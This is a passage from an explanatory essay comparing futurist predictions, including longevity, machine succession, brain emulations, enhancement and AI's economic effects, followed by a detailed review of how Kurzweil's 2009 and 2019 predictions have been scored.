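De Grey replied to Olshansky that the data show only that large gains require breakthroughs against ageing, not that such breakthroughs are implausible. Steven Austad, a biologist who has bet Olshansky that someone alive in 2000 will reach 150, also said the study changed nothing about their bet. They are right that the results of ordinary medicine so far cannot rule out a new kind of treatment. Olshansky's team accepted this, writing that the limits "are not brick walls". This argument supports de Grey's prediction more than Kurzweil's, because de Grey predicts a break with past medicine, whereas Kurzweil starts from a gain of four or five months that he says people already receive.

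The case for a breakthrough rests mainly on animal experiments. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* recounts how researchers nearly doubled a worm's lifespan by silencing one gene. Researchers have also extended the remaining lives of old animals by partly resetting their cells. Results in short-lived species may not carry over to humans. De Grey himself argued that restricting food, which greatly extends rodents' lives, would add little to human lives. In 2004 he proposed a better test, tripling the remaining lifespan of ordinary mice with a treatment begun in late middle age. He thought researchers could probably pass it within ten years with about $100 million a year, but no laboratory has reported doing so.

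Even if medicine stopped most causes of ageing, lifespan might still have a limit. Efimov and colleagues modelled people who aged only through the build-up of mutations in their cells. The liver could last for thousands of years because it replaces dead cells, but neurons and heart muscle cells mostly cannot divide, and the median lifespan was 146 to 194 years. The model excludes large-scale cell replacement, one of the repairs de Grey proposes, so it does not rule out his approach. It does show that replacing brain cells could become essential, and a treatment that replaced neurons would have to preserve the memories stored in their connections.

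Kurzweil expects AI to speed up research on ageing by designing drugs and testing them on simulated patients. Ynetnews reported in July 2026 that most work on ageing itself was still in cells, animals or preliminary human studies. Even if a drug slowed ageing, people would have to take it for years before researchers could tell from death rates how much life it added. For escape velocity to arrive in 2032, treatments that were still experimental in 2026 would have to pass human trials and reach large numbers of older people within six years.

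## Other predictions of what technology will do to humanity

Kurzweil hopes to live long enough to merge with machines. Among other forecasters, some expect machines to replace people, some expect people to redesign their own bodies, and some expect AI to change life about as much as electricity did. Most of their disagreements are about what changes (machines, bodies, minds or institutions), how fast, and whether humans remain in charge.

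| Prediction | What changes most | How fast | Are humans in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People merge with machines (Kurzweil) | Minds and bodies | By 2045 | Yes, in enhanced form |
| Machines succeed humanity | Machines | Human-level robots by 2040, succession later | For a while, through laws and taxes |
| People fight over building superior machines | Institutions, then machines | War late this century | Depends on who wins |
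| Copied minds run the economy | Minds | Perhaps a century of waiting, then a year or two | No, but they may own much of the wealth |
| People alter their genes and bodies | Bodies | Over generations | Yes, though perhaps not as equals |
| People and computers form a global brain | Institutions and minds | Gradually, over decades | Collectively, with nobody in control |
| AI spreads as a normal technology | Institutions | Over decades | Yes |
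| AI adds little to productivity | Some tasks at work | Slight change in ten years | Yes |

The speed of change alone does not determine whether humans lose control or end up safe and rich. Some of these predictions could also come true one after another, for example if gradual change in the 2030s were followed by machine successors in the 2090s.

### Machines as heirs

Hans Moravec, whose hardware method Kurzweil adopted, expected machines to succeed people and welcomed the prospect. In passages from *Mind Children* collected by organism.earth, he argued that humans pass on more and more of what matters through culture instead of genes, and that computers hold a growing share of that culture. He expected that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture would no longer need human bodies and humanity would have been "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

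In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) predicted when robots would reach successive levels of ability. He had noticed that reasoning was easy for computers but seeing and moving were hard. He attributed this to evolution, which has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and on abstract reasoning for perhaps 100,000. He therefore expected robots to develop in roughly the order that animals did: general-purpose robots with the brainpower of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, robots that learn like mammals by 2020, robots that rehearse their actions in simulation by 2030, and robots that reason like people by 2040. His observation about reasoning has held up well, since machines have proved famous theorems. But the reptile-level robots did not arrive by 2010, and machines could reason before capable robots existed.

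Moravec told *Wired* in 1995 that by 2040 there would be no job people could do better than robots, according to a collection of predictions at Elon University. He did not expect people to starve, because owners of automated companies would still collect dividends and everyone else would vote to tax those companies and pay themselves a pension. The retirement age would gradually fall to birth. Moravec called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". Engineers would build obedience to the law into the machines' motives. Anyone who wanted to become superhuman would have to give up their legal rights as a human and leave Earth, with a payment to set up a home in space.

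His later book *Robot* includes a bleaker possibility. In a passage quoted in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), Moravec compares people to the South American marsupials that mostly died out after placental mammals arrived from the north. In a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of land, energy and materials until people could not afford to live. If a field can grow food worth $15 a day to a family or hold solar panels worth $20 a day to a robot company, the company will outbid the family. A family that owns the field can rent it out and buy food elsewhere, but a family with only its labour to sell cannot. Survival would therefore depend on what people own and what the state gives them. Moravec thought taxes could support people in style, "perhaps for a long while".

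The comparison with marsupials holds only if robots compete on their own behalf. But Moravec also argued that engineers could build robots that enjoy serving people. In that case, nothing like natural selection would force people out, and machines would replace humanity only if people lost control or gave it up. His reason for welcoming the change is also weak, because a machine could inherit all of human science and care about nothing that people value. Joy thought that such robots "would in no sense be our children".

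The hope persists. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, describes a recent dinner in Silicon Valley where the host told a group of AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

If machines take over many jobs in the next ten years, incomes will begin to show which of Moravec's two futures is closer. In the comfortable one, governments tax automated companies, and people without work can still pay for housing, food and energy. In the other, the prices of these necessities rise faster than their incomes.

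### Relinquishment or war

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, became alarmed after meeting Kurzweil in 1998 and reading part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled him most turned out to be a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. In Kaczynski's scenario, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines make better ones, until society is too complicated for anyone to run without them and turning them off "would amount to suicide". This happens without people ever deciding to hand over power or machines seizing it. Joy condemned Kaczynski's murders and had feared becoming a target himself, but he thought this argument had merit.

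Joy's own argument was about self-replication, since an engineered germ or a self-copying machine can multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to require little more than knowledge, while nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities. He doubted that defences could keep up, and proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research that is too dangerous. His model was the US decision to abandon biological weapons, which preceded the international ban of 1972.

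The Soviet Union undermined that precedent by signing the ban and then secretly running an enormous biological weapons programme. Joy accepted that inspections would be even harder for commercial technologies. He also thought a breakthrough in molecular assemblers, machines that could build objects from individual molecules and copy themselves, was quite likely within twenty years. Nobody had built one by 2020. Kaczynski's scenario looks more plausible today than Joy's because it requires neither a new weapon nor a hostile machine.

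In *The Artilect War*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected the dispute over relinquishment to end in war. He called the machines in dispute "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ bit operations per second and that a handheld device storing one bit per atom could perform 10⁴⁰, a trillion trillion times as many. "Cosmists" would want to build artilects, "Terrans" would want to stop them, and "Cyborgs" would want to become artilects themselves. The Terrans would have to attack before artilects existed, because they could not win afterwards. The Cosmists would know this and arm themselves in advance. De Garis expected the war to come late this century and kill billions.

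The argument for a pre-emptive strike is sound if both sides are certain that the machines will be deadly and that no agreement will hold. The rest of the evidence is poor. The predicted death toll comes from extending a curve through the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, but no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. The claim that opinion is evenly divided rests on votes at de Garis's own lectures, where 40 to 60 per cent of the audience usually favoured building artilects. People who attend such lectures are hardly typical, and a vote to build artilects does not show a willingness to kill for them. Even de Garis did not belong clearly to either side, since he directed a project to build an artificial brain and described himself as deeply ambivalent.

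A treaty limiting the most powerful AI, with inspections that both the United States and China accepted, would be evidence for Joy's hope that people can agree to stop. Organised attacks on AI companies, or military threats against another country's AI programme, would be evidence for de Garis's prediction. Kaczynski's claim about dependence is easier to test, because a hospital or power company could switch off its AI systems for a week and see whether its staff could keep it running.

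### An economy of copied minds

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a world in which the first truly smart machines are whole brain emulations, or "ems", with the memories and habits of the people they were copied from. Hanson thinks ems could be cheap within about a century, and he uses standard economics to work out what would follow.

A company that needs a thousand programmers could copy one excellent programmer a thousand times. Competition between copies would push wages down close to the cost of renting the computer that runs an em (an emulated human brain). Factories could produce workers as fast as they produce other equipment, so labour shortages would no longer limit growth. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes Hanson's estimate that machine shops today take one to three months to make as many machines as they contain. With some improvement,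 he argues, the whole economy could double every few weeks.

A reader of Econlib (2016) found monthly doubling of output reasonable, because an em needs only hardware, electricity, a building and a network connection. But at that rate, each of these would multiply by 4,096 in a year. If energy use doubled along with output, after about 13 months it would match the power of all the sunlight striking the Earth. Hanson expects ems to use energy far more efficiently than brains do, and their era to last only a year or two, so the scenario does not require growth to continue for long.

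Biological humans would be too slow to compete for jobs, but could live off their investments. If a person's savings doubled every month with the economy, $1,000 would become about $4.1 million in a year. An em could retire on much less by running slowly. Slate Star Codex gives the example of an em whose computer costs $100 a year at normal speed. At a thousandth of that speed, the computer would cost 10 cents a year, which $10 in savings would earn at 1 per cent interest. Both humans and retired ems would depend on busy ems continuing to respect their property.

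Hanson assumed that emulated human brains, or ems, would arrive when ordinary AI was less than halfway to human ability. He probably had the order of events wrong. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in twenty years, and they typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way. At that rate, reaching it would take two to four centuries in total. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, replied that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology. They built cars without artificial muscles and aeroplanes that do not flap their wings. The success of trained networks has since shown that he was right about AI, while nobody has emulated a human brain.

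Much of Hanson's economics would also apply to AI workers, because companies can copy software as easily as they could copy ems. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that ems and AI workers would differ only modestly, since employers would choose the most robot-like people to emulate.

Alexander also had a moral objection. He feared that employers would adjust ems' minds to remove every distraction, until nobody was left to enjoy the growing economy. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Alexander valued leisure so highly that he could not see people devoted to their work as fully human. This is a fair reply about workers who chose such a life, but it does not cover Alexander's worst case, in which the employer controls the part of the em's brain that produces pleasure.

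An emulated mouse that remembered a maze the original mouse had learned would be a convincing sign that ems were on the way. If no such mouse exists by 2036 and trained networks keep taking on expert work, Hanson's route to smart machines will look very unlikely. His prediction about wages could still come true. In jobs that AI can do alone, pay would fall towards the cost of running the AI.

### Altered bodies and the case for refusal

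People might also change themselves by genetic and medical means, without putting their minds into machines. The journalist Joel Garreau's book *Radical Evolution* (2005) describes a proposal to give embryos an extra pair of chromosomes carrying genes that doctors could update and that later generations could switch off. *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present* (Thompson, 2007) summarises the three classes of people that Garreau thought might result. The Enhanced have the money and opportunity to improve themselves and do so, the Naturals have both but decline, and the Rest have no choice.

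Researchers expect smaller gains from simpler methods. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated that parents who chose the best of ten embryos could raise their child's expected IQ by about 11.5 points if scientists could read the relevant genes well. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points using the genetic scores then available. Thousands of genes affect intelligence, each slightly, so editing a few would achieve little. Reproduction is also slow, since a child born in 2027 will turn 18 in 2045, the year Kurzweil predicts for the singularity. Drugs can act on adults much sooner, but no existing drug makes a healthy person dramatically more intelligent.

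In *Transhumanism*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2004) argued that people should refuse such changes. He called transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome the biological limits on human life, one of the world's most dangerous ideas. He argued that equal rights rest on a belief in a shared human essence that matters more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. If some people alter that essence, they may claim superior rights, and others may feel forced to alter themselves too. He also thought that good and bad traits are linked, so that people who could not be aggressive could not defend themselves, and people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. He expected society to accept enhancement in small steps that each seemed reasonable.

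In *Transhumanism*, Bostrom (2004) replied that a conscious alien capable of moral choice would deserve moral consideration without having any human essence. If "essence" just means the capacity for moral choice, a longer life or better memory does not remove it. Equality before the law has never required equal abilities, so it could include people with enhanced abilities.

Bostrom is right about who deserves rights. But his reply leaves out Fukuyama's argument about linked traits, which has some support from animal breeding. Breeders who selected chickens for rapid growth also produced birds prone to weak legs and heart failure. Bostrom agreed that discrimination and unequal access were dangers, and wanted enhancement to be as widely available and affordable as possible. Even cheap enhancement might not be fully voluntary, because parents who would rather refuse it might fear that their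 child would fall behind.

The next ten years will be long enough to see how institutions treat embryo selection, but not how enhanced children turn out as adults. Fukuyama's fear would gain support if only rich families used embryo selection and schools, insurers or employers began asking for genetic scores. Bostrom's position would look stronger if prices fell, public health systems offered the procedure, and the law continued to treat people the same whether or not they had been selected as embryos.

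### A global brain

Francis Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher at the Free University of Brussels, expects the most important new intelligence to be a network of people and computers. In this "global brain", people and machines act roughly like neurons, and no person or program has to understand the whole network.

Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen tried a simple version in the 1990s. They built a web of 150 common English nouns, linked at random, and asked visitors to keep choosing the word most closely related to the one on the screen. The program strengthened the links that people used. If people often went from one word to a second and then to a third, it also strengthened a direct link from the first to the third. Without anyone designing the result, the web gradually came to connect words much as people associate them.

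In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007), Heylighen applied the same reasoning to society. Technology lets people do more with less effort, and the internet makes it nearly free to share the results. An unfinished task then prompts others to continue it. For example, a reader who finds a gap in a Wikipedia article can fill it without a manager assigning the work. Heylighen expected such cooperation to spread because it benefits everyone who takes part. He also doubted that an isolated machine could improve itself into a superintelligence, because intelligence develops through acting on the world and learning from what happens.

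The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had attacked this kind of optimism a year earlier, in *Digital Maoism*. He accepted that crowds can be very good at answering questions with a simple answer, such as a price, but argued that they are bad at deciding which questions to ask. He also thought that treating the crowd as a mind hides the individuals who did the work. Social media have added another problem, because a network can amplify whatever holds people's attention, including falsehoods and anger.

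Large language models fit both accounts, because they learned from the writing of millions of people who were not trying to build them. It is still uncertain whether people will stay a useful part of the network. In the mid-2000s, chess players working with programs could beat programs playing alone, but as the programs improved, their human partners contributed less and less. If mixed teams of people and AI still do clearly better science in 2036 than AI alone, that will support Heylighen's prediction over the prediction that machines will leave people behind. His disagreement with Lanier would depend on whether such teams can choose good problems without a few identifiable people leading them.

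### Heaven, Hell and Prevail

Garreau sorted predictions by whether people or technology determine the outcome. *Stratfor on How Machines Could Affect Human Life* (Garreau, 2015) restates the three scenarios from *Radical Evolution*. In Heaven, which he associates with Kurzweil, technology conquers disease, ignorance and death. In Hell, which he associates with Joy, the same technologies destroy humanity. Garreau objects that both treat a smooth curve of computing power as the future of the human race, pointing either up or down. He prefers Prevail, in which the outcome depends on how quickly people find new ways to work together.

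Garreau gave the example of an observer in the year 1200 who had seen invasions and plague and would have expected little of humanity. The observer could not have foreseen the printing press, which helped bring about the Renaissance, modern science and democracy. Prevail therefore depends on a second curve, the growth of human cooperation, keeping up with the first. Garreau suggested watching for a rapid increase in the ways people connect, and for groups achieving complicated things without leaders, as he thought users of eBay and Wikipedia had.

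In *The Future of Humankind*, a review in Scientific American, Bostrom complained that Garreau had not clearly separated the scenarios. Some of the warning signs are also of little use. One sign of Heaven is that the phrase "The Singularity" enters common use, which is better evidence of fashion than of technological change. One sign of Hell is that disasters are already destroying large parts of humanity, which comes too late to serve as a warning. Prevail is so broad that Garreau includes the passengers of United Flight 93, who stopped the hijackers on 11 September 2001 but all died.

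Garreau also pointed out that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for 70 years, and doubted that this was only luck. Bess takes a darker view of the same period, stressing how close the American and Soviet leaders came to nuclear war in 1962. He concludes that humanity has no fixed destiny, good or bad. We cannot tell from the record since 1945 how much was luck, because a nuclear war might have left no historians to study it.

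One way to look for Garreau's second curve is to measure how long people take to respond to new dangers, such as new methods of AI fraud. The time between the first large losses and an effective defence would shrink with each new method in the Prevail scenario and grow in Hell. For Heaven to be right, health and wealth would have to improve greatly without much deliberate effort to steer the technology.

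Lanier, whom Garreau chose to represent Prevail, rejects the idea that technology drives itself. According to Scientific American, he likes to point out that faster computers do not make software proportionally more useful. In *There Is No A.I.* (2023), Lanier proposed seeing a language model as a new kind of collaboration between the people whose work trained it. He thinks talk of machines with minds of their own lets companies avoid paying those people and taking responsibility for the results. He wants developers to trace whose work contributed most to a given answer, so that those people can be credited and perhaps paid.

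His argument usefully corrects claims that a price trend makes the singularity inevitable. But even if technology has no will, people may still be unable to stop it. Each company may prefer a slower race but still build the next system because its competitors will. Machines can also learn by checking their own answers, as in mathematics, which makes their results harder to trace to human authors.

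Human cloning suggests that people can sometimes refuse a technology. Scientists announced the first sheep cloned from an adult cell in 1997, many countries then banned reproductive cloning of people, and nobody is known to have produced a cloned child. But cloning offers far less profit and military power than AI. Lanier's view would have much stronger support if several competing countries gave up a profitable kind of AI and still did without it ten years later.

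### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to bring large changes, but they think people and institutions will absorb it over decades and remain in control of it. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes AI as "normal" in this sense, like electricity and the internet.

The argument separates several steps that forecasters often treat as one. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate them with language models. Researchers invent the method, companies turn it into products such as a code editor, a few people start using them, and eventually everyone else changes how they work. A better model immediately affects only the first step. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that adoption will lag decades behind what the technology can do.

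Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came some forty years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why caution can be sensible. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but when independent researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases and produced many false alarms.

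Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people tried chatbots quickly. About 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a very capable system can do little harm if people limit its access, check its work and keep the ability to stop it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Stephens quotes their view that superintelligence is "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not greatly outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

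In a follow-up post in May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AGI is not a milestone, because no level of ability would produce sudden effects. An atomic bomb, by contrast, has an immediate, visible effect. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and people may lose control within a few years. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with writers of that scenario. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it soon. That concession leaves them disagreeing mainly about whether and when such a system will arrive.

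Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, replied to the original essay in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that doctors, lawyers and programmers had begun using chatbots within a couple of years, often without waiting for their institutions' approval. A similar critique from 2026, *AI is not normal technology*, adds that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, though even if so, that does not make it false. A legal scholar writing for Jotwell argued more narrowly that even if the essay is right about catastrophes, its argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and job losses.

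Slow adoption would also do little to prevent an intelligence explosion, because AI companies don't need anyone's permission to use their own systems for research. AI could therefore improve itself greatly inside a few companies while hospitals and courts had hardly changed. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to base their case against an explosion on the bottlenecks within AI research instead.

A good test is how long people take to let AI work unsupervised after it has proved able to do a task. Once trials show that AI diagnoses a disease better than doctors do, a hospital could let it decide alone within two years, which would favour Alexander, or still require a doctor's signature after ten, which would favour Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor would also be wrong about the limits of AI if it decisively beat the best human teams at political forecasting.

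### A productivity gain of less than 1 per cent

The Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu has made one of the smallest estimates of what AI will add to the economy. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, for small changes, the gain in total productivity equals the share of the economy's work that a technology affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on that work.

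He first took an estimate that AI could help with about 20 per cent of tasks. Another study suggested that using it would be profitable for only about 23 per cent of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks. *Don’t Believe the AI Hype*, Acemoglu's essay for a general audience, gives the savings. Experiments with writers and customer service staff suggested that AI cut labour costs by 27 per cent. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of such tasks, so the overall saving was 14.4 per cent. The result is

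0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent over ten years

Acemoglu thought even this figure was too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports that he expected output to rise by 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the decade, including the effect of the investment that AI would attract. Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI* contrasts this with Goldman Sachs's prediction that world output would rise by 7 per cent over ten years.

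The predicted gain depends almost entirely on the share of tasks that AI can profitably do. Even if AI made 4.6 per cent of tasks free, the formula would give a gain of only 4.6 per cent. If AI could profitably do 40 per cent of tasks at half the cost, the gain would be 20 per cent, or about 1.8 per cent a year. The figure of 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision that used prices from before the recent collapse in the cost of AI answers, so it is probably much too low for the AI of 2026. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out that his framework has four ways for AI to raise productivity, including improving tasks that machines already do and creating new tasks. His estimate covers mainly the automation of existing human tasks and help for the people doing them. It also leaves out faster scientific research, which could matter more than everything else.

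Early measurements gave mixed results. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed American workers in late 2024, and those who used generative AI said it saved them 5.4 per cent of their working hours. The researchers calculated that, spread over all workers, this could mean a productivity gain of about 1.1 per cent. A gain of that size within two years of ChatGPT's release would be more than Acemoglu expected in ten years.

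But people can misjudge how much time they save. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. They used tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied official wage records for 25,000 workers in Denmark rather than relying on workers' own estimates. They found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours up to 2024 in 11 occupations that use them heavily. This does not rule out a gain in productivity, because employers might keep the benefit or workers might take it as easier days.

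The gain Acemoglu forecasts would be almost impossible to see in national statistics. A rise of 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over ten years is between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent a year, which is less than the usual revisions to American productivity figures. Goldman Sachs's 7 per cent is about 0.7 per cent a year, which would be visible over a decade if little else changed. American productivity has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1947. If it grew by an average of 3 per cent a year from 2026 to 2036, and fastest in the industries that use AI most, that would show that Acemoglu's estimate was far too low.

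## How Kurzweil's dated predictions turned out

Nobody can check most of the rival predictions until the 2030s, but the dates for many of Kurzweil's have already passed. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, describes life in 2009 and 2019 in short statements that readers can compare with what happened. Scores for his predictions range from 7 to 94 per cent, mainly because the scorers disagreed about what counts as correct.

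### Kurzweil's own count

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, assessed 147 predictions for 2009 from that book. He judged 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 per cent. In March 2026, RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026) still gave 86 per cent as the accuracy of his forecasts in general, although the figure covers only one book's predictions for one year.

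Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it was likely to come true within a couple of years. He argued that the book gave its dates by decade, and that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries. For example, he had predicted that the best supercomputer of 2009 would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second. The fastest machine at the end of 2010 ran at about an eighth of that speed, but IBM was already building one that would reach the target in 2012. Calling this a near miss is reasonable, because supercomputers were improving so fast that an eightfold shortfall meant a delay of only about three years.

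Other verdicts are harder to defend. Kurzweil predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this essentially correct after counting the printer and other devices on a desk, and added that chips with several processors would soon push the total past a dozen. He also marked as correct a prediction that most users would have servers at home, reasoning that an ordinary computer or a digital video recorder could count as one.

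IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the science journalist John Rennie, attacks this way of scoring. Rennie reports that Kurzweil had given an even higher figure in January 2010, when he counted 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 of them (94 per cent) correct or essentially correct.

Rennie's main complaint was that many of the predictions have loopholes. In a 2005 talk, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to build into clothing and surroundings. Taken literally, this was false. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would take over much of what computers did, the change had already begun, because BlackBerry smartphones had been on sale since 2002. On cancer, Kurzweil could have claimed some credit however new drugs turned out. His 1999 book predicted only that a new class of drugs would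 help to reduce the disease. But it also contains a dialogue in which a character from the future tells him the drugs have eliminated most cancers as major killers, and he answers that he was not willing to predict that.

Rennie also thought some of the successes were unoriginal. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and databases. But by 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. The prediction can still be right, but it is weak evidence that Kurzweil's method can reveal things other people have missed.

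### What outside assessors found

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University, organised the first large independent check. His *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) divides the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of them on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong's instructions, in a companion post with the same title, gave the predictions two extra years, until 2011, to come true. He told the volunteers not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt or mark statements down for being obvious.

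The assessments were almost evenly split, with 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, at 30 and 57 per cent. Unlike the first group, its members could choose which statements to judge and were not told to judge each one separately from its neighbours, and either difference might have lowered the score.

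Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019. In his call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he said each would receive the statements in random order and use the same five-point scale. Thirty-four people responded, 24 of whom judged every statement, for a total of 3,078 assessments. The results given in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* add up to 101 per cent, presumably because of rounding.

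| Verdict on the 2019 predictions | Share of assessments |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

The assessors often disagreed. Armstrong measured this with the standard deviation of the scores for each statement, which is 0 if everyone agrees and 2 if half choose "true" and half "false". The average deviation was 0.97, or about one step on the scale. The highest was 1.7, for the claim that computing would be so widespread that a student's lack of a computer would rarely be an issue.

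The assessors agreed unanimously on only five statements, and marked all five false. Two concerned phone calls with three-dimensional images so realistic that people could not tell whether the other person was physically present. The other three concerned a fully convincing artificial sense of touch, popular for medical examinations and sex, and often preferred to physical contact even when a partner was nearby. The statements with the best average scores were that an underclass would still exist, and that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while privacy remained a major political issue.

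The percentages in the table are shares of assessments, not of predictions. The programmer Dan Luu pointed out in 2022 that if each statement's scores are averaged, only 3 of the 105 statements round to "true", while 32 round to "false". But averaging is a severe test. If eight of ten assessors choose "true" (1) and two choose "false" (5), the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true".

Luu also scored Kurzweil's predictions himself, using a Wikipedia list that Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited in support of the 86 per cent figure. Luu accepted 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate, or 7 per cent. He required every part of a prediction to be true and gave no credit for technology that arrived late. The few successes tended to be safe predictions, such as continued economic growth without a global collapse. But Luu worked from a summary instead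 of Kurzweil's text. He also rejected some predictions that he thought might be technically true, because the world as a whole did not look as Kurzweil had imagined it.

| Scorer | Predictions for | Number | Right or nearly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
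| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 1985 to 2019 | 59 | 7% | 93% |

### Why the scores differ

Kurzweil and Armstrong disagreed on how many predictions the book makes for 2009, and the way a scorer divides the text affects the result. For example, Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The first claim was false and the second true, which counts as one success out of two if they are scored separately but as a failure if they are scored together. Strict scoring is especially harsh on long sentences, because a sentence that makes three independent claims, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, has only a 34 per cent chance of being entirely right.

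Splitting predictions can also lower a score. The three predictions about touch that were unanimously judged failures all depend on one technology, so one mistake by Kurzweil counted as three failures.

Words such as "routinely" leave a lot of room for argument. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 most routine business transactions would take place between a person and a virtual personality. Armstrong first checked ten of the predictions in *Kurzweil's predictions*, where one commenter argued that the voice menus on company phone lines should count. Another replied that those menus could recognise only a few fixed responses.

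Kurzweil often counts a prediction as correct if the product exists. He defended a prediction about displays in eyeglasses by saying he had never claimed they would be common. But he also marked as correct his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be commonly used in 2009, while citing a forecast that one leading type would make up 6 per cent of the chip market by 2015.

Obvious predictions can raise a score without showing foresight. Suppose a forecaster makes 50 safe predictions, of which 90 per cent come true, and 50 bold ones, of which 10 per cent do. The overall score is 50 per cent, far from the rate for either group. It is hard to decide afterwards which predictions were bold, because whatever happened tends to look inevitable. It would be better to compare Kurzweil's score with that of a well-informed person who wrote down similar predictions in 1999, but nobody has found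 a good set. Armstrong suspected that most people would have done much worse than Kurzweil.

People also tend to be generous when they mark their own work. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, the futurist Andy Hines accepted Kurzweil's tally as essentially sound and judged 88 per cent of his own forecasts from the 1990s correct or essentially correct. Outsiders can mark too harshly if they do not know that a product exists. Kurzweil follows new products closely and helped develop some that he cited, so he knew more about what was available but may have overestimated how many people used it.

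### One prediction under three rules

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would commonly use "translating telephone technology" for many pairs of languages, and that personal computers would routinely include it. An English speaker, for example, would talk normally and a Japanese friend would hear Japanese. In October 2009 a company released Jibbigo, an iPhone app that translated speech between English and Spanish. Versions for Japanese, Chinese and Iraqi Arabic followed in 2010, and Jibbigo became the most popular iPhone app in Japan a few days after its launch there.

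| Rule | What it requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's | The technology is available and likely to become popular within a couple of years | Essentially correct |
| Armstrong's | By 2011, Americans use it as commonly as a reader in 1999 would have expected | Probably weakly false |
| Luu's | Every part is true by 2009 and the technology works well | False |

Kurzweil published the first verdict. The second seems to follow from Armstrong's instructions, since few Americans were translating their phone calls in 2011. The third follows Luu, who rejected a similar prediction from Kurzweil's 1990 book because speech translation still barely worked in 2010. Under his own rule, Kurzweil gets credit for seeing where the technology was heading. The other two rules are more useful to someone deciding when to start a business that depends on it.

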